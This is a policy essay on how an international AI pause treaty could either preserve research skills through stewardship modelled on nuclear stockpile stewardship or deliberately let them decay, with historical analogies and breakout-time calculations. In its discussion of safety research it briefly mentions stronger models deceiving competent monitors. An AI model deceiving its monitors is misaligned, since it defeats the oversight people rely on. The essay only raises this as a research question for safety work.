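The table applies this calculation to equal rivals for whom a 12-month lead is decisive. In the first four rows, research capacity would double every year if skills did not fade.

| Compute and skill during the pause | Window at month 0 | Window at month 12 | Window at month 24 | Window stays above 6.89 months until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, skill lasts | 12 | 7.0 | 3.9 | Month 12.4 |
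| Compute grows, skill halves every 24 months | 12 | 9.3 | 7.0 | Month 24.8 |
| Compute grows, skill halves every 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | No end |
| Compute grows, skill halves every 6 months | 12 | 19.0 | 27.9 | No end |
| Compute frozen, skill lasts | 12 | 12 | 12 | No end |
| Compute frozen, skill halves every 24 months | 12 | 17.0 | 24 | No end |

Breakout time shrinks during a pause if computing capacity grows faster than skills fade (γ > κ). With a skill half-life of 24 months, forgetting cancels half the growth in capacity, and the last date for cooperation moves from month 12.4 to month 24.8. With a half-life of 12 months, breakout time stays constant, and with a shorter one it lengthens as the pause goes on. However, the 28 months in the fourth row require a drastic loss of skill. With a half-life of six months, staff would have a sixteenth of their former skill after two years.

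If governments froze compute, any loss of skill would lengthen the window. The 24 months in the last row applies if the cheater's compute also stays flat during the breakout and a decisive lead means 12 months of work at that level. A cheater that could add chips at the old pace from the start of the breakout would need 19 months.

### How fast skills would have to fade

The break-even half-life is the doubling time of compute divided by its elasticity, where research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of the elasticity. Gan's inputs are six months and 0.5, which gives 12 months. Both inputs may be wrong. The *AI chips* page from the research group Epoch AI gives a doubling time of nine months for new global computing capacity as of October 2026. If the total stock doubled at that pace, the break-even half-life would rise to 18 months, and slower forgetting would be enough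 to offset the growth in compute.

The elasticity may be higher than 0.5, though. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, cites the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7. With Epoch AI's nine months, the break-even half-life falls back to about 13 months.

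Relying on skill decay would be much harder under Plan A. Forethought calculates that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 in that scenario, which would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster if the deal broke down. To offset that, researchers would have to lose 96% of their skill in three years. Compute grows more slowly from 2034, and a skill half-life of between one and a half and four years would then be enough to offset the growth, but breakout time would already have shrunk.

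Nobody has measured how fast an idle AI team forgets. The nearest evidence comes from factories, and the estimates vary widely. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post on shipbuilding, Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that shipyards lost 15–25% of their knowledge a month, a half-life of roughly two to four months. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used wartime records from the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting. The blog post gives the corrected rate as 3–6% a month, a half-life of about 11 to 23 months.

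At the lower estimate, skills might fade just fast enough to offset the growth in computing power, or much too slowly to do so. Shipyards are different enough from AI laboratories that I would not conclude more than that from the comparison.

### Why the real delay could be shorter

The formula assumes that a cheater's skill stays at its reduced level for the whole breakout, but the cheater would also be practising during that time. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study of aircraft production by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas. Costs rose slightly around strikes on two production lines, then quickly returned to normal. The economists attributed earlier findings of heavy forgetting largely to factors that other researchers had left out, such as parts shortages. Managers kept the lines running during the strikes,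 and a strike is much shorter than a pause, so the study is weak evidence about a team that dispersed years ago. It does suggest that people who return to a working organisation recover quickly.

If staff regained their skills quickly, most of the breakout time added by decay would disappear. In the table row where skill halves every 12 months, staff are at a quarter of their former level by month 24. If they returned to full skill after three months of work, the cheater would need 5.7 months to gain its lead, compared with 12 if they never improved and 3.9 if they had forgotten nothing. As long as skill comes back in full, decay cannot add more time than the retraining takes.

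AI agents also limit the benefit of fading skills. Suppose models do half the research, people do the other half, and only the human half fades. Capacity cannot fall below half however much people forget, so the loss offsets at most one year of compute growth. The window would be at most 7.0 months at month 24 and back to 3.9 by month 36. Gan's pause starts when AI has already automated machine-learning engineering, so the models' share might be well above half by then. Capacity could fall further, though, if agents still got stuck without experienced people.

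The κ in the formula is also the cheater's rate of forgetting, so a covert project that kept its staff in practice would still need only 3.9 months at month 24. Even if the cheater's staff did forget, a slower restart on the other side would reduce the gain. With a half-life of 24 months, decay adds about 3.2 months to the cheater's task at month 24. If it adds more than that to the other side's restart time, the response window is shorter than it would be without decay. Matched safety research also works against decay, since it gives laboratories a reason to keep skilled people at work.

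### Freezing compute

If compute is frozen, the breakout window depends much less on guesses about forgetting, because it stays at 12 months even if nobody forgets anything. Forethought leans towards something like this, suggesting a ban on new chip factories and new compute, then letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. It argues partly that governments could easily lift a chip ban later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. This approach has serious drawbacks. Forethought thinks raising capability through compute is probably safer, because developers can run very large models whose reasoning people can read. Software advances are also more likely to leak to covert projects, and in the formula a leaked advance has the same effect as extra chips.

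Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives a reason to let compute grow during a pause. A laboratory that resumes with more chips passes through dangerous capability levels faster, so it spends less time exposed to their risks. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff removes about seven times as much risk afterwards as it adds during the wait. Gan notes that the result could reverse if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolved.

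A treaty may not have to stop chip production to guard against a covert project, because the relevant growth rate is that of the chips the project can use in secret. The draft by Scher and colleagues would track new chips as factories make them, which could keep hidden compute nearly flat while the world's total stock grew. Tracking would not slow an open breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and takes over the data centres on its territory. The government could then use the whole national stock, so breakout time would have lengthened only if skills had faded faster than that stock had grown.

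## How a treaty could keep skills alive on all sides

In Gan's model, every month a compliant country needs to restart its programme leaves it one month less to respond to a cheater. Stewardship is a way to keep that restart time short by having each side's teams go on practising, within limits, throughout the pause. Setting up stewardship takes six steps. Drafters choose the skills to keep, set the permitted work, match it across the parties, fund it, test how fast each side could restart, and report the results. None of the three plans described earlier spells this out, so the AI half of each step is an extrapolation from the closest precedent, American nuclear weapons work since explosive testing stopped.

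### The conditions attached to the test ban

By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium, which successive presidents have kept, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). On 11 August 1995 President Bill Clinton announced that he would negotiate a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. In the same speech, which appears in the United Nations' *Statement on a comprehensive test-ban treaty* (1995), he also set out "safeguards", the conditions on which the United States would join. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for four such conditions in 1963 in return for supporting a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

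There are six conditions in the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997):

- a stewardship programme, with a broad range of experiments, to maintain confidence in existing weapons
- modern laboratories whose research would attract and retain good scientists
- a basic capability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the United States
- research on better ways to monitor the treaty
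- intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes
- an understanding that the president would be prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer vouch for a weapon they considered critical

The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force, but the programme went ahead. Under the U.S. Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021), the programme's first purpose is to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, and its second is to keep the weapons safe and reliable without underground tests.

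### Choosing the skills

Before 1992 the US nuclear weapons laboratories trained designers by having them design weapons. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002), an ethnographic study of Los Alamos, describes a cycle in which physicists, engineers, machinists and technicians designed a device, built it and exploded it in Nevada. One device could take from six months to five years, and several were always under way. Newcomers learned by taking part, and successful tests confirmed the veterans' skill.

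After the moratorium the laboratory kept its experts but gave them a different job, judging whether defects and ageing in existing weapons mattered. "We're not designers anymore," one of them told McNamara, adding that some colleagues disliked the idea. A senior designer said that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only ever had nuclear tests, and asked who would certify the experts' replacements. Work on new weapons had stopped too. Martz (2014), in a Los Alamos paper, says designers had kept up their skills through both that work and testing.

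Someone who was 30 at the last American nuclear test is now 64. Almost everyone who will vouch for the weapons from now on has learned from simulations, smaller experiments and the records of old tests, and there is little good evidence on how well that works. In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, Buffett (2013) concluded that neither the working environment nor the data systems at the Livermore laboratory helped people pass on tacit knowledge. The paper is student research by an Air Force nurse at the Air War College, and Buffett wrote that nobody had yet studied the question. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson reports in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that the Livermore designers he last spoke to had great confidence in the stockpile, but only a nuclear explosion could fully check whether that confidence is justified.

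Some skills have probably improved. In *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) argue for cutting back the stewardship programme, but they also argue that the United States now learns more about nuclear explosions from stewardship science than it did from testing. It seems likely that today's staff understand the physics better than their predecessors but have less experience of finding out that their predictions were wrong.

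Congress later tried to restore the design practice through the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program* requires officials to "continually exercise" every capability needed to conceive, design, build, certify and deploy a nuclear weapon, and to pass direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. Teams can build and fly prototypes, and they plan how to certify a weapon without exploding it. They also stay able to build prototypes of foreign weapons when intelligence agencies need to understand those weapons.

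Even a large and well-funded stewardship programme let some production skills lapse. In November 2026 the government announced that it had regained the ability, after 20 years, to make a specialised material used in its nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

An AI treaty would therefore need an explicit list of skills to maintain. The strongest candidates are skills that fade with disuse, that files and AI agents do not preserve, and that a restart would need. Examples are finding faults in a training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks, coordinating the teams that handle data, hardware and training, and judging which results from small models will hold for large ones.

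Inspectors' skills need preserving as well. Buffett describes how Germany struggled with a dramatic fall in the number of nuclear science students after deciding to phase out nuclear power, even though its regulators had to keep the remaining plants safe until the last one closed. Inspectors policing a pause must be able to recognise a disguised training run, and that will be harder if nobody they can learn from has managed a training run for ten years.

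### Setting the permitted work

The test ban sets a zero-yield limit. Parties may not set off any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, but they may run subcritical experiments, which stop short of one. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 American subcritical experiments between the 1992 moratorium and May 2024, and officials planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Much of the rest of the work relies on supercomputer simulations, fusion experiments with giant lasers and archived test data.

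A compute cap draws a similar line for AI teams but leaves them less room for practice. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. That is long enough to rehearse the start of a frontier-sized run, but not its fifth week.

One way round this is a replica run, in which a team repeats an old training run with a known result while inspectors watch, then deletes the new weights. The nuclear debate produced a similar idea. Gusterson recounts that in 1992 the physicist Ray Kidder wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, an approach closer to the one Russia later took. The United States instead lets its weapons change as it refurbishes them, and relies on its scientists' judgement that they still work.

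Copying an old design keeps production staff busy, and rivals learn little from it, but it gives designers almost no practice. Repeating an old training run would likewise give more practice to the people who operate a cluster than to the people who decide what to try next. It would also need an exemption from a cap as low as MIRI's. Repeating a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would use fifty times that cap and occupy the same 20,000 chips for about 58 days. Inspectors would have to require the old code, because a team allowed to improve the training recipe would be doing research on training methods.

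### Matching the work and paying for it

The United States adopted its safeguards on its own, and the test-ban treaty does not oblige anyone to match them. Russia, France, Britain and China run similar programmes, according to Prager and Córdova Carrizales. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the United States began pushing for such visits with China only in 2026. An AI treaty could build in reciprocity from the start by giving each side the same number of stewardship staff, the same allowance of operations and the right to watch the other's exercises. Safety research is the natural work to match first, because doing so lowers the risk of a long pause by about a third in Gan's simulation.

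Equal practice would help one side more than the other, though. In November 2025 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued against resuming nuclear tests, saying Russia and China would gain more from them because the United States has tested far more often and has much better computers. In AI, the country that had managed fewer large runs would learn more from each one the treaty allowed. The leading country might accept replica runs only of systems that both sides had already matched.

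The American programme employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers. The government spent $2 billion on its research and technology in 2019 and asked for $4.2 billion for 2026. Congress approved about $3.3 billion in the regular budget and $0.4 billion in a separate law, and the request for 2027 is $4.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The NNSA, the Department of Energy agency that looks after the weapons, has a total weapons budget of $20.4 billion for 2026, but that pays for factories and warheads as well as expertise.

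An AI programme would not need to build lasers, and most of its chips would already exist, but someone would have to pay its staff. A company barred from training new frontier models has little commercial reason to keep the team that could do it. Governments could pay directly or make a stewardship team a condition of running large data centres. They would also have to protect funding for newcomers, who are easy to neglect when existing staff seem sufficient. For 2027 the NNSA requested nothing under the heading of academic programmes, which had received $100 million the year before. House appropriators described the change as part of a realignment and told the agency to make sure it still had a strong supply of talent.

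### Testing readiness and reporting it

How quickly the United States could resume nuclear testing depends heavily on what counts as resuming. Since 1993 the official goal has been the ability to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. A 2022 policy specifies 36 months for a test of a weapon from the existing stockpile with limited instruments. A 2011 Department of Energy report gave six to ten months for a small test done for political reasons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*.

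Much of the delay is legal. A 2012 National Academies study found that complying with environmental, health and safety rules would take longer than restoring equipment or meeting a test's technical requirements, and a president could waive many of those rules in an emergency. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010 and relies on its other experiments to keep people in practice. Because no one has ordered a test, the timetable remains an estimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* recalls that the break in testing from 1958 to 1961 ended quickly, but the people who restarted had been away for only three years.

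A restart that took 24 months would be useless in an AI pause of the kind Gan models, because the follower would have caught up long before the leader resumed. Even a restart that takes a month or two makes voluntary cooperation end much sooner. AI stewards would have to be able to restart within weeks, which means practising far more actively than the nuclear laboratories do.

The parties could use drills to measure how well each side has kept its skills. Inspectors would choose a date without warning and time how long a team took to get a full-sized cluster training stably, then stop the run at the permitted number of operations. Every party would use the same definition of a restart, so that none could quote the time for a difficult restart for itself and the time for an easy one for its rival. A drill would also show how quickly the team could resume frontier training if its country abandoned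 the treaty, which the other parties would want to know.

Congress receives a nuclear stockpile stewardship plan every year, and the heads of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command assess the weapons annually. The Federation of American Scientists counts 27 years in which the laboratory directors and the NNSA's head certified that there was no technical reason to test. An AI treaty could similarly require each party to report every year on whether there is a technical reason to restart, and to send its answer to the other parties along with staff numbers, operations used and drill times. Anyone who thought safety required a restart would then have to make the case in writing.

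### Pressure to test since October 2025

At the end of October 2025 President Trump instructed the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, although the National Nuclear Security Administration, not the Pentagon, would do the work. The next day the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the test moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association. The association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* reports that on 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion were of weapon systems and would involve no nuclear explosions for now. A White House official later said nothing had been ruled out.

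The administration's April 2026 budget request had no line for nuclear testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). In May, Wright said the country did not need to resume explosive tests, though he and the NNSA's head acknowledged that the president could choose to (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee then asked the NNSA for a briefing on its readiness to test. On 30 September the agency set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives to improve detection of other countries' small nuclear tests, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America’s Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026).

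More than a year after the instruction, the moratorium has held. Stewardship probably helped, since officials could say that the weapons worked and that no test was needed to prove it. But the same programme keeps a test possible, and a president who wants one for political reasons does not have to show a technical need. An AI pause would have the same weakness if one leader could order a ready team to resume work.

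### Does safety research need stronger models?

The case for stewardship is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because many of the people keeping up their skills while they waited for a restart would also be trying to make it safe.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause altogether, made the best-known version of this argument in 2023. Belrose reasons that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so alignment depends on repeatedly building models, seeing how they misbehave and correcting them. A pause would interrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than existing ones. Belrose thinks the field lacked this process before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and spent their time on theory and toy experiments, most of which, in Belrose's view, turned out to be irrelevant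 or misleading.

Belrose adds that better chips would pile up during the pause. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, and lifting the pause could make the whole gain available to developers at once. Models would then improve too quickly for anyone to correct one before the next arrived.

This argument rests on an optimistic view of alignment. Developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, which no parent can do with a child's brain, and Belrose thinks this makes alignment tractable as long as people can keep iterating. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be irrecoverable will see less value in iterating.

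Belrose was writing about a pause at the level of GPT-4. A pause agreed now would leave researchers with far stronger models, which can already do part of the research themselves, so a return to pure theory looks unlikely. The argument still holds for failures that only a stronger model could commit. Researchers would not learn much about how a stronger model would deceive a competent monitor by studying one that is too weak to do so.

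One critic of the MIRI draft objected that safety research needs computing power, money, talent, and capable AIs to serve as research assistants and experimental subjects, as well as time. The critic would test how strong a model people can work with safely, then do alignment research on models close to that limit. Plan A relies more heavily on the same idea, since it calls for years of alignment work by expert-level AIs. If such models doubled the pace of safety research, one year with them would produce as much research as two years without them. This would improve safety only if building the models added less danger than the extra research removed.

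Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that alignment is probably a hard technical problem and that nobody can yet be confident in a proposed solution. In their view, a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and the methods for telling whether a stronger model is safe to work with are too immature for a treaty to depend on. They also want time to work on problems that do not obviously require stronger models, such as misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

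Another participant in the discussion expected that by the time governments signed an agreement, models would already be about as strong as anyone could safely allow. This commenter thought researchers could get much more out of existing models, but doubted that anyone could make fundamentally smarter assistants acceptably safe at scale. Both sides accept that safety researchers would find strong models useful. They disagree about whether a gap remains between the strongest available model and the strongest safe one, and whether anyone could measure it.

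A possible compromise in that discussion was to let safety researchers petition the international body when a particular experiment needed more computing power. The body could provide it if independent experts confirmed that there was no alternative. How much this helped would depend on how often the experts agreed.

The overlap between safety and capability research makes any such exemption harder to write. Belrose cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made models less harmful and also much more useful. Belrose concludes that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capability research is on hold. But a treaty drafter can make use of this overlap, because if the two kinds of research are nearly inseparable, a programme that permits one will also advance the other.

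A treaty could judge a project by its effect rather than its stated purpose. Inspectors could have a team train two small models with equal computing power, one with the new method and one without, and classify the method as capability research if it made the model much more capable. This test would miss methods that improve models only at large scale, and strict inspectors might stop useful safety work.

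Stewardship under a fixed ceiling addresses only part of Belrose's case. Researchers stay in practice and can study today's models, but they don't get stronger ones. Anyone who accepts Belrose's whole argument would want a rising ceiling, as in Plan A, or no pause at all.

### How stewardship goes wrong

Permitted work tends to expand beyond its original purpose. When the nuclear programme began in 1994, its strategy stated that nobody was designing new weapons, Prager and Córdova Carrizales note. In 2018 an official review rejected a "rigid" policy against new nuclear capabilities. The NNSA set up projects under the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to run at least two rapid development efforts at once. Congress then created a programme to develop new or modified weapons, aiming to produce the first unit within five years of a project's start, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.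 Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. This work has not yet produced a weapon, but it began as practice for designers and now has production as its goal.

Rivalry with Russia and China would probably have led to work on new weapons anyway, so stewardship does not deserve all the blame. The gradual move toward new weapons also stayed within the limits of a test ban, which forbids explosions but not designs.

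An AI treaty has a weaker limit because a compute cap restricts only the number of operations, and better methods get more ability out of each one. A team could in principle reach the forbidden capability gradually without ever exceeding the cap. Drafters could lower the cap as methods improve, but that would shrink the practice runs that the stewardship programme exists to provide.

Staff may also leave because they lack real projects. Los Alamos designers missed designing, and AI engineers have more job options than those designers had. Belrose expected that a pause covering only some countries would drive the least safety-minded researchers to the others. Under a worldwide pause, some would move to ordinary software work, and a covert project could tempt others with the chance to build something new. Replica runs and surprise drills may not keep people who joined a laboratory to do what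 nobody had done before. More ambitious work would help keep them but would also increase creep, and a treaty cannot fully avoid that tradeoff.

Finally, the people who keep a capability ready may come to want to use it. Prager and Córdova Carrizales expect many who work in the nuclear weapons complex to resist any cut to stewardship, and they warn that new designs could create internal pressure to test them. The record so far is more reassuring. Recent calls for testing have come mainly from politicians and former officials, while laboratory directors kept certifying that tests were unnecessary and Hecker argued publicly against them. Many of the weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had opposed a test ban. Stewardship later gave the laboratories well-funded work that did not depend on tests, which may partly explain why their leaders could accept doing without them.

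AI companies would be harder to satisfy than nuclear weapons laboratories, because nobody makes money from a nuclear test and a new frontier model could be worth billions. Staff who held shares would gain personally from a restart. A treaty could put stewardship teams on a public payroll and require them to give up their shares, but governments would then need another way to compete for people whom the industry pays very well.

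## How a treaty could let skills decay

Engineered decay would leave no team ready to restart frontier AI work. Closing the laboratories would not be enough to achieve this. A treaty would have to ban the work itself and the teaching and publishing that pass it on. Governments would move staff into other jobs, split up teams that know how to work together, take away their tools and records, and keep newcomers out of the field. No published AI proposal contains all these steps, and the only one that openly aims at the loss of skill is a forum comment about chip makers. But individual steps do appear in current proposals, and governments have tried most of these steps on other technologies.

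### Bans on research and teaching

The most detailed legal text is Article VIII of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues. It would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites or get around the compute cap, better techniques for making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international office would sort this research into a controlled class, which could continue under monitoring, and a banned class. Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research. The list is long to stop anyone from spreading a project across borders, for example by hiring an engineer in one country to operate chips in another. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

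Scher and colleagues want the ban because methods improve even when computers do not. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, below their ceiling of 10^24. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold by itself.

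The rule against teaching would also make uninvention more likely, which the draft does not set out to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument for uninvention depends on the last experienced people dying without successors, and the rule would stop them from training any.

Plan S, the near-total shutdown that the AI Futures Project describes, depends on AI research becoming taboo and progress slowing at least tenfold. One reviewer thought a taboo would not be enough, because AI research has a vaguer boundary than human cloning and policing it would take intrusive surveillance. In the online discussion of the project's scenario in July 2026, another participant doubted that the regulators in Plan A could slow progress in methods more than twofold. In the participant's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new technique, an American agency of 200 people spends months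 on emails and diplomacy, and rival companies copy the technique before anyone acts.

Whether progress slows twofold or tenfold makes a large difference over a long pause. If better methods normally cut the computing needed threefold a year, ten years at half speed would cut it 243-fold, while ten years at a tenth of the speed would cut it only threefold.

A stricter commenter wanted to dissolve the laboratories and make it illegal to found or invest in new ones, to pay AI researchers, or to train as one. The commenter reasoned that most progress comes from researchers giving their discoveries away, as Google's researchers did when they published the transformer. Plan A would instead make research on methods public, so that no company gains much by racing to find better ones. Methods can't be made secret again once they are published, so a coalition that began with Plan A could hardly switch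 to letting skills decay later.

### Taking the chip industry apart

Another participant in the July discussion made the proposal that openly aims to destroy know-how. Under it, China, the United States and its allies would destroy a large share of existing AI chips and the factories that make them. They would also destroy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment for building those machines. The teams at all the companies involved would disperse so that institutional knowledge was lost. The commenter guessed that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, even if everyone went at full speed after the treaty collapsed.

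The AI researcher David Krueger had made a similar case in April 2026 in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. Krueger writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, relies on knowledge that no single employee has. Krueger thinks this is why China's industrial spies, who have succeeded in other industries, have not managed to copy TSMC. Under Krueger's proposal, governments would buy out the companies in the supply chain and pay a mark-up to people who handed in unregistered chips.

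Chip making fits the uninvention argument much better than AI training does. If a chip company splits up, newcomers would struggle to operate the machines it leaves behind, whereas they could simply rerun an AI developer's code. But the same factories and skills also produce chips for phones and other devices. Krueger thinks consumers would give up little by going back a decade, since phones and laptops have hardly improved. A reader of the post asked whether this meant closing TSMC entirely. The question matters because TSMC would keep many of its people in practice if it went on making good phone chips.

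A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the July proposal might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry, which also applies to Plan S, was a covert project with no large legal rivals. The commenter answered that AI chips mostly break after about five years, so a hidden project would struggle once it could not buy replacements.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and decided against it. They agree that a country starting without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build them. But they think inspectors can track chips and check how people use them, so they do not think the longer breakout time clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips. Their treaty's Executive Council could, however, limit annual chip production so that no party could stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence soon after withdrawing.

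| Step | Closest AI proposal | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the work | MIRI draft, Plan S | Where permitted research ends |
| Ban teaching and publishing | MIRI draft | What to do about existing papers and courses |
| Move people to other jobs | MIRI draft, which cites a post-Soviet precedent | Who pays, and whether the new jobs keep old skills alive |
| Break up teams | July forum comments, for chip makers and AI laboratories | How to stop a team from regrouping abroad |
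| Remove tools and records | July forum comment and Krueger, for chips and factories | Code and experiment logs |
| Stop new entrants | July forum comment, by law, and Plan S, by taboo | Students trained in countries outside the treaty |

### Germany after Versailles

After the First World War, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles imposed most of these steps on one country, Germany. It limited the army to 100,000 men and banned an air force, according to the text reproduced by the French Senate. Other articles banned tanks and submarines. Every establishment that made or designed weapons had to close within three months, except for a limited number of approved sites, and arsenals had to dismiss their staff, according to HistoryCentral's copy. Germany also had to surrender special machinery for making military equipment.

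The treaty also restricted military training. Under the articles in the U.S. State Department's *Recruiting and military training*, Germany had to abolish its military academies, apart from a few schools just large enough to fill officer vacancies. Universities, veterans' societies, and shooting and touring clubs had to stay out of military matters. Officers had to serve for 25 years and other ranks for 12, so that the army could not build up a reserve by training large numbers of men. Germany also had to stop its citizens from leaving to join foreign armed forces.

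The German army broke these rules from the start. German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* records that it hid weapons and gave arms, money and training to an illegal paramilitary force. Its most useful evasion was keeping skills in practice abroad. From 1925 to 1933 German pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and for the last few of those years German officers learned to use tanks at a school called Kama, near Kazan. In 1922 three German shipbuilders set up an office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for countries such as Finland, Spain and Turkey. The German navy put its first new submarine into service in June 1935, the same month Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again.

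The historian Ian Johnson, who worked in 23 archives, argues that Germany could not have started the Second World War without its secret work in the Soviet Union. In the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, he says that almost every tank Germany had at the start of the war drew on engineering done there. This is a strong claim that can't be tested, and Johnson has written a book about the alliance. Versailles did set Germany back, since the flying school at Lipetsk produced only a little over a hundred fighter pilots and a large air force had to wait for open rearmament. But Germany kept a core of people who could teach others.

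A core of that size might be enough for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. A covert school no larger than Lipetsk could maintain the skills of a comparable group.

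However, Germany needed another country to host its secret bases, and it found one that had not signed the treaty. A worldwide ban with rules like the MIRI draft's would leave fewer possible hosts, though a single government outside the ban might be enough.

Versailles also pushed skill into a field its drafters had not thought of. The treaty did not mention long-range rockets, and in the early 1930s the German army began paying engineers to develop them. The United States hired many of those engineers after 1945. Scher and colleagues anticipate this kind of substitution. Their proposed treaty would let its governing bodies extend the research ban to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

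### Fifteen years without battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to lay down almost no new battleships for ten years, and a second treaty in 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936. The treaties were meant to stop an expensive arms race, not to erode shipbuilding skills, so their effect on British industry shows what happens to skills when a treaty simply removes the orders.

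The holiday allowed Britain two battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which entered service in 1927. Five British companies made heavy armour before the First World War, but only three did by the mid-1930s. When rearmament began, Britain was so short of armour that it bought some from Czechoslovakia. New guns and turrets also took so long to make that the navy fitted its last battleship, *Vanguard*, begun in 1941, with 15-inch guns and turrets from the First World War.

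Hull-building skills held up better. *King George V*, the first British battleship laid down after the holiday, took just under four years to build, less than *Nelson* had taken. Shipyards had stayed busy with cruisers, destroyers and liners, whereas there was little demand for thick armour or giant gun turrets outside battleships. The new class's main guns had embarrassing failures, most famously when *Prince of Wales* fought the German battleship *Bismarck* in 1941. These failures are poor evidence of lost skill, since the ship was barely finished and the turrets were a new and complicated design. *Nelson*'s turrets had also given trouble for years, even though their designers had plenty of recent practice.

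Japan went through the same holiday, yet in 1937 it began building *Yamato*, with the largest guns ever mounted on a warship, and had the ship in service four years later. Evidently not every country lost the ability to build quickly because of the holiday, even if it left Britain short of armour and turrets.

By analogy with warship building, an AI pause would erode only the skills that no other work required. Running a data centre is like building hulls, which other customers also need, while diagnosing a training run that has used tens of thousands of chips for weeks is closer to making gun turrets, which they don't.

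### What Iran learned and kept

The 2015 Iran deal restricted learning as well as equipment and uranium. For ten years, it allowed Iran to test only four advanced centrifuge designs with uranium, in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium from the tests. Iran agreed not to use computer models that simulate nuclear explosions, and not to develop certain detonation systems without approval. It also agreed to turn Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, into a physics and technology centre, and not to enrich uranium there for 15 years. An AI treaty could similarly convert a frontier laboratory to other work.

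These limits worked mostly by keeping Iran's engineers from gaining new experience. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran first exceeded the limits on uranium and then, in September 2019, dropped those on research. Its engineers installed and ran many advanced centrifuges. Britain, France and Germany complained repeatedly that the knowledge Iran was gaining was irreversible. A new deal could have removed the uranium and the centrifuges, but not what the engineers had learned from running the machines.

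By early 2022, American officials were telling reporters that even if the nuclear deal were restored, Iran's breakout time would be well short of the year it had been under the original deal, largely because of what Iran had learned about advanced centrifuges.

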